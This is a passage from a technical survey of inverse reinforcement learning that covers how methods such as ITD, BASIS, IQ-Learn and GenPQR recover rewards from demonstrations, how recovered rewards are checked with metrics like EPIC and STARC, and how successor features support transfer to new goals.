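with a constant c that sets the strength of the second term. The quantity Q(s, a) − V(s) is the logarithm of the action's probability, so the first term is ITD's behavioural cloning loss again. The second term is the squared reward. Shifting Q by a function of the state leaves the first term unchanged, and the second then selects the shift that makes rewards small where the expert spends its time.

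This preference selects a specific reward, but not necessarily the expert's. In the three-state world, a very light penalty of this kind selects a reward of almost 0 for going left and for being at Goal, and about −0.45 for going right and for each step in Trap. This reward implies that the expert is avoiding Trap, when it is actually attracted to Goal. Random transitions add another bias. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains that one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of a Bellman target, but that squaring the error adds the variance of the next state's value. A squared penalty computed from single transitions therefore also favours rewards under which the next state's value varies little.

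Given one demonstration on each of five simulated bodies, IQ-Learn came close to the expert or slightly exceeded it on every one. On the humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL, which trains an opponent network. On the one-legged Hopper, the rewards computed from Q had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in other environments. They suggest fitting an explicit reward model to the trained Q. ITD already trains such a model, but it also depends on the dynamics through F.

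### Retraining agents on the inferred reward

Filos and colleagues tested ITD's reward directly. They ran ITD on recordings of experts, discarded the learned policies, and trained a new agent by trial and error on the inferred reward. The score is the new agent's true return, scaled so that the same kind of agent trained on the true reward scores 1. The three environments were:

- Roundabout, a traffic simulator in which the other cars leave at the first or second exit
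- CoinGrid, a seven-by-seven grid with coins of three colours, recorded from agents that preferred different colours
- FruitBot, a video game that the agent sees as raw pixels, in which it steers around obstacles and collects or avoids objects.

The table gives the mean and standard error over three runs.

| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
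| SQIL | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL, new agent trained on its reward | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| ITD, new agent trained on its reward | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |

The Roundabout result is good evidence that the inferred reward captured most of what mattered to the drivers. ITD also had the highest mean on CoinGrid, but its error range overlaps with GAIL's, and three runs are too few to separate them. On FruitBot, ITD was no better than copying the expert's actions. An agent trained on the true reward would have scored 1 there, so ITD's score of 0.35 suggests that the inferred reward was poor, or at least hard to learn from. The competing methods had a small advantage throughout because they received labels identifying the task behind each demonstration.

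Retraining is a stricter test than watching the imitator, because the reward has to work for an agent that explores on its own. But the new agent was trained in the expert's environment, where solutions A, B and C would all lead it to the same behaviour, so it could score highly with any choice of F.

In CoinGrid, Filos and colleagues mapped each of the four learned base features over the grid. One was most active at red coins, one at green and one at yellow, and the fourth also responded to yellow. Weighted sums of these features can express a preference for any colour. This suggests that the features represented the objects the agents cared about, although F could have given every square some arbitrary extra value. Performance fell when there were too few features, because φ could not express all the differences between the agents' goals.

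ITD's recordings contain no rewards, but the full PsiPhi-Learning system also includes a learner that acts in the environment and receives rewards for its own tasks. The system trains φ to predict these rewards through the loss ‖φ(s, a)·w_own − r_own‖, where w_own is the learner's preference vector. On held-out Roundabout recordings, behavioural cloning predicted a little over 80% of the other drivers' actions correctly, and ITD alone did about as well. When φ was also trained on the learner's own rewards from a series of tasks, accuracy rose to about 95%. This shows that real rewards can improve the features the learner uses to understand others, although the experiment measured predictions of actions, not of rewards.

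### Training the features on known rewards first

In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) argue that people infer each other's goals quickly because they already know which goals are plausible. For example, someone walking towards a wall probably wants to reach the light switch rather than that spot on the floor. Their method, BASIS, gives the learner similar experience by training it on several tasks with known rewards before it sees the expert.

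All the tasks share the same states and dynamics. The learner has one network for φ, one for ψ that also receives the task's label, and a preference vector w_k for each task. It trains them by acting in the environment, with three losses:

- The value loss fits Q = ψ·w_k to the task's rewards using a softened Bellman equation, which matches the soft-optimal model of the expert.
- The reward loss, ‖φ(s, a)·w_k − r‖, makes the base features and preferences reproduce the rewards that the learner received.
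- The TD loss, ‖ψ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′)‖, makes ψ agree with φ, without changing φ.

The learner then receives demonstrations from an expert whose goal was not among the training tasks. It keeps φ, starts from the trained ψ, and initialises the new preference vector w to the average of the old ones. It adjusts w and ψ with the behavioural cloning loss to predict the expert's actions, and uses the TD loss to keep ψ consistent with φ. The inferred reward is φ·w. BASIS uses nearly the same losses as ITD, but it fixes the features before it models the expert's behaviour, whereas ITD derives them from that behaviour.

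### Why this narrows the ambiguity

With φ fixed, the learner cannot add G(s) − γE[G(s′)] to the features when fitting the expert's actions, so only w remains ambiguous.

φ is worth holding fixed because it was trained on known rewards. Suppose training had mixed some G into the features. The reward loss for task k would then be zero only if G(s)·w_k = γE[G(s′)·w_k] for every state and action. The largest absolute value of G·w_k would have to be at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. Each training task therefore rules out shaping in the direction of its own preference vector, and d tasks with linearly independent preference vectors would rule it out for all d features. BASIS used 64 features but only 3 training tasks in one environment and 10 in another. Its training rewards rule out shaping in any combination of their preference vectors, but they don't constrain the other directions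 in φ, which are whatever the network happened to produce. Starting w at the average of the old preferences at least places the learner among the constrained combinations.

In the three-state world, suppose that one training task gives a reward of 1 per step at Goal and another gives 1 per step at Trap. Two features, "at Goal" and "at Trap", are enough to represent both rewards. The reward that ITD found in solution C is no longer possible, because no weights on these features can penalize the action of going right. The choices of the expert that goes left 99% of the time still determine only the difference w(Goal) − w(Trap), which is 0.51. If ψ stays correct, gradient descent from the average preferences (0.5, 0.5) ends at about (0.76, 0.24). This assigns the expert a positive reward for being in Trap, which comes entirely from the starting point.

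### When the reward is outside the span

BASIS can infer only rewards that are weighted sums of its features. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of successor features, since features chosen in advance may miss important aspects of the environment.

Sometimes the learner can still explain the behaviour, but with the wrong reward. Suppose the world has a third exit, leading to Swamp, but the features are still only "at Goal" and "at Trap". The expert likes Swamp and goes there 99% of the time, dividing its errors equally between the other two exits. Weights of about −0.59 on both features predict these choices exactly. The learner would infer that the expert dislikes Goal and Trap, and would expect it to be just as happy in any fourth place that lacks both features.

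If that fourth place also had an exit from Start, no weights could explain why the expert chose Swamp over it. With accurate successor features, the learner would have to predict that the expert takes the two exits equally often. But BASIS penalises disagreement between ψ and φ rather than forbidding it, so the behavioural cloning loss can distort ψ until the learner predicts the expert's choices. The learner might then imitate the expert well while its reward φ·w remained wrong, and a test of its behaviour would not reveal the error. A TD loss that stays large would be a warning sign.

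Letting φ change during inference would allow the learner to represent rewards that a fixed φ can't, but would also let it shape the reward again. Abdulhai and colleagues tried this in one of their driving environments and found little difference. The expert's goal there was a new combination of qualities rewarded in the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the goal involved qualities those tasks hadn't rewarded. They acknowledge that someone has to design training tasks relevant to the expert's goal, which is hard to do when that goal is unknown.

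### How well BASIS infers a new goal

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in three environments with ten random seeds each. In Fruit-Picking, a grid world, each training task rewarded one of three colours of fruit. The expert had a mix of preferences that the learner had never seen: 80% for red, 20% for orange and none for green. The other two environments simulated driving on a highway and on a roundabout, with rewards that depended on speed, lane, distance from the car in front and avoiding collisions. The expert in these environments had a new combination of targets, such as keeping a distance of 10 at 28 metres per second on the highway.

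BASIS was compared with IQ-Learn, a method called inverse Q-learning, and a version of BASIS's network pre-trained on demonstrations of other tasks instead of on rewards. The main measure was the value difference, the expert's true return minus the learner's. In Fruit-Picking, BASIS reached a value difference of 15 after 10,000 demonstrations. The expert's return was 40, so the learner's was about 25, a little over 60% as much. This was far from expert performance, but it was the best result of any method. In both Fruit-Picking and the driving environments, BASIS surpassed the other methods' final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. On the highway, where the expert preferred the left lane, BASIS kept to it 80% of the time and IQ-Learn 60%. BASIS also predicted the true rewards more accurately than the other methods in all three environments.

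The comparison counts demonstrations but not the earlier training, in which BASIS practised in a simulator with known rewards. IQ-Learn and inverse Q-learning had no such practice. This is reasonable if demonstrations have to come from people and simulations are easy to run. But the results then reflect the benefit of known rewards at least as much as the quality of the inference.

The value difference is also weaker evidence about the reward than the retraining test used for ITD. Abdulhai and colleagues define the value difference for a policy trained on the inferred reward, but they describe deriving the test-time policy from the inferred ψ and w. This policy can do well even if the inferred reward φ·w is inaccurate, because the behavioural cloning loss trains the policy directly on the expert's actions.

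One ablation skipped the training on known rewards and learned successor features and preferences from the demonstrations alone. It matched or beat all three competitors in Fruit-Picking and on the highway but did badly on the roundabout. A second ablation kept the earlier training but replaced the successor features with an ordinary action-value network, which it then adapted to the expert's actions. It beat two of the three competitors on the roundabout. The full method did better than both ablations in every environment, so each part contributed. The first ablation's results suggest that the successor features accounted for much of the performance in the two easier environments. Without the earlier training, however, nothing constrained reward shaping, and the measure could not detect it.

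### Two-step methods since 2022

The experiments with ITD (2021) and BASIS (2022) both used small simulated worlds. Recent work keeps ITD's order of steps, from choices to values to rewards, but explicitly addresses the unknown function F.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from solution B in the table, which classification alone can find. Getting the expert's own reward takes outside information. The method, GenPQR, asks the user for a weighted average of the rewards in each state,

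Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s),

where μ is a set of weights on the actions and g(s) is a known number. In the simplest case, μ puts all its weight on one action whose reward is known. Economists often use the option of doing nothing, and set its reward to zero. GenPQR then solves an ordinary Bellman equation for a value Q,

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[ Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b) ],

and obtains the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s). The paper proves that this is the only reward that satisfies the constraint and explains the behaviour.

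The expert's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and the user has to supply it. If a number is wrong, the recovered reward is unique but wrong. For example, Goal and Trap each offer only one action, so setting the reward of one action in every state to zero would give both states zero reward. If the reference action at Start were going right, GenPQR would then return a reward of 4.6 for going left and 0 for everything else. BASIS instead requires a set of relevant tasks, and needs no reward from the expert's own task.

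The experiments used 100 random seeds and a simulated decision problem in which one action was known to have zero reward. With 200 recorded trajectories in which the expert seldom took that action, GenPQR's rewards had a correlation of 0.66 with the true rewards. The correlation was 0.46 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learned only from the zero-reward action. With 2,500 trajectories in which the expert took that action more often, both methods reached 0.73.

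Another experiment shows how real rewards can resolve the ambiguity even when the actions that led to them were not recorded. GenPQR received 2,500 trajectories of behaviour without rewards, and a separate data set of states and the rewards that followed, without actions. The second data set gives the average reward in each state, which serves as g(s). With 5,000 of these extra trajectories, the mean squared error of the inferred reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used the zero-reward action alone. A hospital might have such data if it kept detailed treatment records without outcomes, and separate outcome data without treatment details.

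*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. A classifier can't list all such actions, so the method trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into expert-like actions through many small corrections. The direction of the corrections shows how the action's log-probability changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert, Q changes in the same way, up to a factor of the temperature, so the method can train a Q network to match these slopes.

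Slopes can't determine the height of Q in each state, and Chen and colleagues prove that their Q is correct only up to a function of the state, the counterpart of F. They estimate this offset in a separate stage, requiring it to keep the implied rewards small along recorded transitions and to give a value of zero to absorbing states, which represent the end of a task in their setting. A final network learns the reward from the Bellman equation. Each stage runs once, without repeatedly training a policy and revising the reward.

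Across six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen, pushing a block and a robot hand with a pen, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones over five runs. The best competitor reached 0.69. IQ-Learn reached 0.53, well below the 0.99 it reached on Hopper. The method was about two to three times faster than the fastest competitor on each task, including the time to train the diffusion policy. Removing the offset made the results worse on every kind of task, so choosing F well helps even when the agent stays in the same environment.

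The choice still rests on convention. The zero-value rule suits tasks that really end. In the three-state world, it would give Goal and Trap a value of zero, and the method would have to explain the expert's preference by a reward for the act of going left. The method also depends on dense demonstrations, and its results got worse when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of them.

When the work is done in stages, errors from each stage carry over into the next. GenPQR's error bound grows when the expert is nearly deterministic, because small errors in a tiny probability become large errors in its logarithm. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares estimating the reward before solving a new task with doing both together, and finds that only the separate approach passes on one of the error terms directly.

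Like BASIS, behaviour foundation models prepare features before any expert demonstrations are available, but they do so on a larger scale. Their features are also fixed at that point, so they cannot be adapted to the demonstrations. But most of these models learn their features without rewards, so there is less reason than with BASIS to expect a new expert's reward to be a weighted sum of those features.

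## Checking a recovered reward

A recovered reward can train a good imitator even if it differs from the expert's reward, so it needs to be checked separately from the imitator's performance. The checks that take the least work miss the most errors.

### Predicting actions and comparing numbers

The easiest check is to test how well the reward predicts the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations. With human experts it is often the only check possible, since nobody knows their true reward. It can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy, such as solutions A, B and C for ITD. Predicting individual actions well also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour over a whole task.

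In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic. A neural-network reward predicted the moves of 36 of 41 unseen ships better than a linear reward did. But the complete routes it generated were 12 to 14 times the right length, while the linear reward's routes were about three-quarters of the right length. Networks that used no reward, and predicted the next move from the voyage so far, predicted moves better than either reward.

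If the designer knows the true reward, as in a simulation, they can compute the recovered reward's average squared error, but this can be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. In the three-state world, where the true reward is (0, 1, 0), adding 1 to every state's reward gives an error of 1, and the reward (5, 1, 0) has an error of 25/3 ≈ 8.3. Both changes are harmless in this world because they differ from the true reward only in directions that don't affect behaviour. The reward (0, 0.4, 0.6) has a smaller error, 0.24, but it makes the agent go to Trap.

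The mistake in (5, 1, 0) would show up if the agent could wait at Start. Under this reward, waiting forever would be worth 50 and leaving for Goal 14, so the agent would wait and earn a true return of 0. Swapping the exits would not expose the mistake, because an agent with either reward would still go to Goal.

### Training a fresh agent

A more demanding check is to train a new agent on the frozen reward, as in the tests of ITD, and measure its true return or its value difference from the expert. A value difference of 5 is hard to interpret unless we know how far apart the returns of good and bad policies are. The difference can also be negative if the expert makes mistakes. For example, an expert that goes left 99% of the time earns 8.91, while an agent that always goes left earns 9. In the original three-state world, neither measure would show anything wrong with the reward (5, 1, 0).

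Checking a recovered reward requires training a new agent on it, because a policy trained alongside the reward can perform well even when the reward is faulty. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy against each other, in a simulated maze. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL's own policy had a return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward averaged −27.3 over nine seeds. The learned reward was apparently reasonable only for the moves the original policy made.

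McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar problem with rewards learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour. On HalfCheetah, training the original agent for longer between rounds of comparisons raised its return but lowered the return of new agents trained on the learned reward. They suspect that most of the clips then showed good behaviour, so the reward was a poor guide for an untrained agent.

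The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal results for new agents in three environments. But in one of them, a glucose monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when the agents trained for much longer than the original agent had.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and if the result is poor, either the reward or the reinforcement learning could be at fault. Chen and colleagues trained agents on their recovered rewards in the maze and kitchen tasks. For pushing a block and handling a pen, they checked only whether the reward gave good trajectories higher scores than poor ones. This check takes less compute, but it can't detect whether the reward is also high for behaviour that none of the trajectories contain.

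### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing two rewards directly, without training an agent. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores positive scaling.

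For a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state, the transformed reward is γ times the next state's reward, minus a constant. In the three-state world, EPIC therefore compares the rewards of the states the agent moves into. No real move leads into Start, so the 5 there affects the EPIC distance only if the coverage distribution includes impossible moves.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for one reward, its return under a second reward is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ) below the best possible. D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖₂ is the size of the second reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution seldom includes moves that the optimal policies make. The bound holds even under new dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the moves that become possible.

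Comparing learned rewards on impossible moves is unreliable, because a network's output for a move such as a robot teleporting across a room is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, a distance between rewards that draws next states from a model of the environment. In a robot-arm task, EPIC placed a reward learned from preference comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to reward labels, although agents trained on the first had a return of 33 and agents trained on the second had a return of 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, and it becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves have almost equal rewards.

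Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a given environment. One version takes a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and computes

c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

where V is that policy's value under R and S′ is now the actual next state. This is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The method divides c by its overall size, to remove scale, and measures the distance between the results. Under the true reward in the three-state world, c is 4.5 for going left, −4.5 for going right and 0 elsewhere. The rewards (1, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 0) give exactly the same numbers.

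The table gives the distance of each reward from (0, 1, 0), with STARC rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Learned reward | Squared error | EPIC, real moves only | EPIC, all pairs of states | STARC, original world | STARC, waiting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 1, 0) | 8.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.35 |
| (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.24 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.97 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike in that environment. Write J₁(π) for a policy's return under R₁. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

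J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. There is also a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward where this one uses the range of returns. A reward of 1,000 at Start would make EPIC's bound enormous without changing what is at stake in the choice between left and right.

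Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the EPIC and DARD distances each had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual loss, and the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The ranking was sensible, but a single estimate would have been hard to interpret on its own.

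All these distances need a true reward to compare with. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting large clusters more. But methods that share a wrong assumption could also produce similar rewards.

### When episodes can end early

Many simulators end the episode when a robot falls over or finishes its task, and learning algorithms usually treat all later reward as zero. Adding a constant to the reward can then change which policy is optimal, because the agent collects the constant only while the episode lasts.

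Suppose the agent can wait at Start, and the episode ends after one step at Goal or Trap. Under the true reward, going to Goal at once is worth 0.9 and waiting forever is worth 0. If we add 1 to every reward, going to Goal is worth 2.8 and waiting forever is worth 10, so the agent never leaves Start. Lowering every reward can instead make the agent end the episode early. If only Trap ends the episode and every reward is 2 lower than the true reward, going left to Goal and staying there is worth −11, while going right to Trap is worth −3.8, so the agent goes to Trap.

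*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the sign of a reward can distort results when episodes can end early. A common version of GAIL uses the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, where D is a network's estimate of how expert-like an action is. In one test on Hopper, the network was left untrained with D fixed at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's return, more than behavioural cloning did, because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls and staying upright therefore earns more reward. On robot-arm tasks that called for speed, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

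Their remedy is to treat the end of the episode as a state with its own learned reward, which made imitation work on the robot-arm tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this can fail when an episode can end in several ways. If much of the reward comes from ending the episode, the agent may not distinguish success from failure. *LS-IQ* (2023) finds a related flaw in IQ-Learn, which assumes that absorbing states have zero value.

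Rewards close to an expert's log-probabilities need particular care. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies agents that use an action's shortfall from the best action as their reward. The best action should then earn exactly zero, so small errors can determine whether the total reward around a loop is positive or negative. An undiscounted agent never finishes if the best loop's total is positive, but does finish if it is negative. The sign of this total was highly predictive of differences in performance over 1,080 runs.

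### Looking inside a learned reward

Another approach is to examine what the reward network responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks on true reward labels, which should be easier than inferring rewards from demonstrations. In one grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal square. Sensitivity maps suggested that the network's output depended only on whether a goal was still visible. Tests with artificial inputs confirmed this. The output was close to 1 when there was no goal anywhere, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them.

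Even so, agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Its outputs were wrong but still favoured the right behaviour. An object that erased all the goals would presumably have exposed the flaw, since the reward would have led agents to seek it out.

In the video game Seaquest, the network relied on the score display, and its output became noisy when the score was hidden. A new agent still achieved a return of 540, compared with 934 for the true reward. In Breakout, hiding the score hardly affected the output, but the new agent scored only 90, compared with 259 for the true reward. Inspection is useful for finding possible faults, but training a new agent is still necessary to learn whether they matter.

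### A protocol

A test of whether a method has recovered the expert's reward could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the test cases aside first.** Use simulated experts with known rewards, and keep some experts, goals and dynamics out of both reward learning and feature training. This is especially important for methods that choose their own training environments, such as that of Villin and colleagues. Include one environment that redirects existing actions, one that adds a choice, and one where episodes can end early. In the three-state world, swapping the exits exposes a reward made of log-probabilities, while allowing the agent to wait exposes (5, 1, 0).
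2. **Freeze the reward.** Choose settings and stopping times without using the true reward. Report action prediction and a STARC distance for each test environment, and give errors separately for states the expert did and did not visit.
3. **Train new agents.** In small worlds, plan exactly with the new dynamics, as Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do in theory, so that any loss comes from the reward. Elsewhere, train some agents for several times longer than the method did.
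4. **Run the baselines.** These are the true reward, constant rewards of +1 and −1, behavioural cloning, the cloned policy's log-probabilities used as a reward, and at least one competing IRL method.
5. **Repeat both stages.** McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards per setting and trained five agents on each, which is a good standard for cheap simulations. Five rewards with three agents each is a reasonable minimum elsewhere. Average over the agents first, because 50 agents trained on ten rewards are not 50 independent tests of the method.

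Scores can be compared across environments by rescaling them so that agents trained on the better constant reward score 0 and agents trained on the true reward score 1. An environment can't test the recovered reward if agents trained on the true reward do no better than those trained on a constant one. In the remaining environments, a recovered reward fails as a training signal if new agents trained on it score below, say, 0.9 in the expert's own environment, or if their scores collapse with longer training. It fails as an account of the expert's goal if it passes in the expert's environment but, in any of the changed environments, agents trained on it score below 0.9 or do no better than agents trained on the cloned policy's log-probabilities. The 0.9 threshold is a convention, so it should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

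## Pursuing a new goal in the same environment

A learner can use an expert's demonstrations even if it has a different goal, because it can evaluate the expert's successor features with its own preference vector. With several experts, it can compare their policies at every step and take the action with the highest value under its own preferences. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement (GPI).

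### Choosing among known policies

Suppose the learner has successor features ψ₁, …, ψₙ for n policies, and its own preference vector is w′. In state s it computes ψᵢ(s, a)·w′ for every policy i and every action a, and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax over a of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w′.

In the next state it compares them all again, and a different policy may win.

For example, a corridor might have a green coin two steps to the agent's left and a red coin three steps to its right. One expert wants only green coins and the other only red, and each stops once it has its coin. A coin's value is multiplied by 0.9 for each move after the first. A learner that values both coins at 1 therefore values the green expert's policy at 0.9 and the red expert's at 0.81, so it goes left. Once the green coin is gone, only the red expert's policy has any value, so the learner turns round and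 takes the red coin on its seventh move, for a total of 0.9 + 0.53 = 1.43.

GPI can produce behaviour that no expert showed. If both coins are worth −1, the agent's least bad option at first is to step left and then follow the red expert, which delays the red coin until the fifth move and has a value of −0.66. After that step, the least bad option is to step back to the right. The agent therefore moves back and forth and never takes a coin, although either expert would have taken one.

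Barreto and colleagues prove that

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ),

where Q is the action value of the GPI policy under the new reward, Qᵢ is that of old policy i, and ε is the largest error in the learner's estimates of the Qᵢ. To see why, suppose first that the estimates are exact. An agent that applies the rule once and then follows the best old policy does at least as well as any old policy alone, because that policy's own action was among the options. Applying the rule for a second step, and then a third, can't make things worse, by the same argument. With inexact estimates, each choice can cost up to 2ε, and these costs add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ) after discounting.

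Taking the maximum over many estimates favours those that are too high. Barreto and colleagues point out that a single overestimated value may determine the action, so their algorithm keeps updating the successor features that produce the highest estimate. Filos and colleagues train two sets of successor features and act on the lower estimate.

In the first experiments with GPI, an agent moved through four simulated rooms while the rewards for three classes of object changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of an older method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, the agent practised moving a two-jointed arm to four of twelve targets, and it also improved at reaching the other eight. In both tests, the agents learned from rewards without demonstrations.

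### What a new goal can cost

The guarantee compares GPI with the old policies, all of which may be bad at the new goal. A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues compares GPI with the best possible policy. If the rewards of two tasks never differ by more than δ on any step, switching tasks changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). The best policy for the old task loses at most that much, and the best policy for the new task gains at most that much, so on the new task the old policy falls short of the best one by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ is at most the length of the longest feature vector, φ_max, times the distance between the two preference vectors.

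Filos and colleagues extend the theorem to features and successor features that contain errors. Their appendix gives the loss as

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max‖w′ − w_j‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w′‖δ_ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ) ],

where Q* is the value of acting optimally for the new goal. This holds for every demonstrated policy j, so the nearest one gives the tightest bound. The four terms are:

- the distance from the new preference vector to the demonstrated one, times φ_max
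- the largest error δ_r in writing a reward as a weighted sum of the learned features, counted once for the old reward and once for the new
- the error δ_ψ in the successor features, multiplied by the length of the new preference vector
- δ_r again, because a small error on every step accumulates in the values.

If γ is 0.9, the features have length at most 1, and the new preference vector is 0.1 away from the nearest demonstrated one, the loss without estimation errors is at most 20 × 0.1 = 2. For comparison, a reward of 1 per step gives a discounted return of 10. A reward error of only 0.01 raises the bound to 20 × (0.1 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 4.4. The effect is much larger over longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, the same reward error raises the bound from 20 to 224, which is too large to be useful when a reward of 1 per step gives a return of 100.

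The appendix assumes a finite number of states and demonstrators that are exactly optimal for their own rewards, whereas ITD models them as soft-optimal. Adding the demonstrator's shortfall on its own task to the bound easily fixes this mismatch. A harder problem is that the learner can't calculate the bound, because δ_r is the worst error in any state, including states nobody visited, and w_j is the best fit to the demonstrator's true reward, which the learner never sees. The theorem is better read as showing that it matters to have a similar goal among the demonstrations and, above all, accurate features.

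Later versions relax other conditions. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) covers any new reward in the same environment and measures the distance between tasks by their largest difference in reward. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for changed dynamics, which is zero when the dynamics are the same.

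### The CoinGrid test

Filos and colleagues tested transfer to new goals in CoinGrid, their seven-by-seven grid of coloured coins. The demonstrations came from agents that collected only red coins or only green ones. They then tested the full PsiPhi-Learning system, which also acts and receives its own rewards, on four combinations of the two colours. They compared it with the imitation method SQIL, using a separate SQIL model for each combination. The best possible score is 1.0.

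| New goal | PsiPhi, no practice | SQIL, no practice | PsiPhi, 1 episode | SQIL, 1 episode | Both, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect red, avoid green | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid red, collect green | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid red and green | −0.4 ± 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

SQIL's scores without practice are what one would expect from an agent that picks up every coin it meets. PsiPhi seems to start in much the same way but correct itself during the episode, because it refits its preference vector to the rewards received so far before every move. Its scores in the "no practice" column therefore reflect some learning from rewards. After one full episode, PsiPhi scored perfectly on all four goals, including the one that neither kind of demonstrator had come close to showing. SQIL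 needed 100 episodes, but the paper gives no scores between 1 and 100, so the true figure may be lower.

The result is good evidence that features and policies learned partly from demonstrations can be reused, but not that the system recovered any demonstrator's reward. The agent got its new preference vector from regression on rewards in the new task, and its policies from the demonstrators' successor features. Deleting the demonstrators' preference vectors after training would not have changed how the agent acted.

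A recovered reward would matter if the new goal were built on the old one, as when a robot is told to do what its owner does, but more quietly. Potential shaping would still be harmless because the dynamics haven't changed, but an error in the reward's scale could lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In the three-state world, an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 when it is really about 2 infers a reward of 0.51 per step at Goal instead of 1. If the new goal is the expert's reward plus 0.7 per step in Trap, the best choice is still to go left to Goal, but the observer's agent compares 0.51 with 0.7 and goes right to Trap. The CoinGrid experiments did not test goals built on the expert's reward.

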